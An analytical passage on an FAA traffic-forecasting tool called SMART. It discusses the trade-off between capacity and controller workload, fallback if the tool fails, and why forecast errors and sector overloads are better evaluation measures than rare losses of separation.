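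The FAA faces this choice because it wants SMART both to increase airspace capacity and to ease controllers' workload, and it can get some of each but not the full benefit of both. The choice also affects how well planners can cope with an outage. If SMART fails in the middle of a day with plenty of spare capacity, they can go back to their older tools and accept some delays. On a day planned close to every sector's limit, those tools may not be accurate enough to keep traffic at that level. Once FMDS is the command centre's main system, the older tools may no longer be available.

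The FAA could measure most of this quickly. If SMART forecast the traffic in 50 sectors every 15 minutes, 50 days of use would produce 240,000 forecasts to compare with the actual traffic. Many of the errors would be related, since one storm affects several sectors for hours, but there would still be enough data to show whether SMART does worse in bad weather and whether it beats the forecasts planners used before. Developers could also run it on recorded days from past summers and winters, which an autumn trial doesn't cover.

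Losses of separation would be much less informative over the same period. Those 50 sectors would run for a combined 60,000 hours, so at an assumed rate of one loss every 10,000 hours, about six would occur. A 25% increase would add one or two, too few to distinguish from chance. Sector overloads are a better early warning because they are more common and happen before the controller runs out of time. The FAA has published the minutes and gallons saved, but not how often a sector received more aircraft than SMART predicted.
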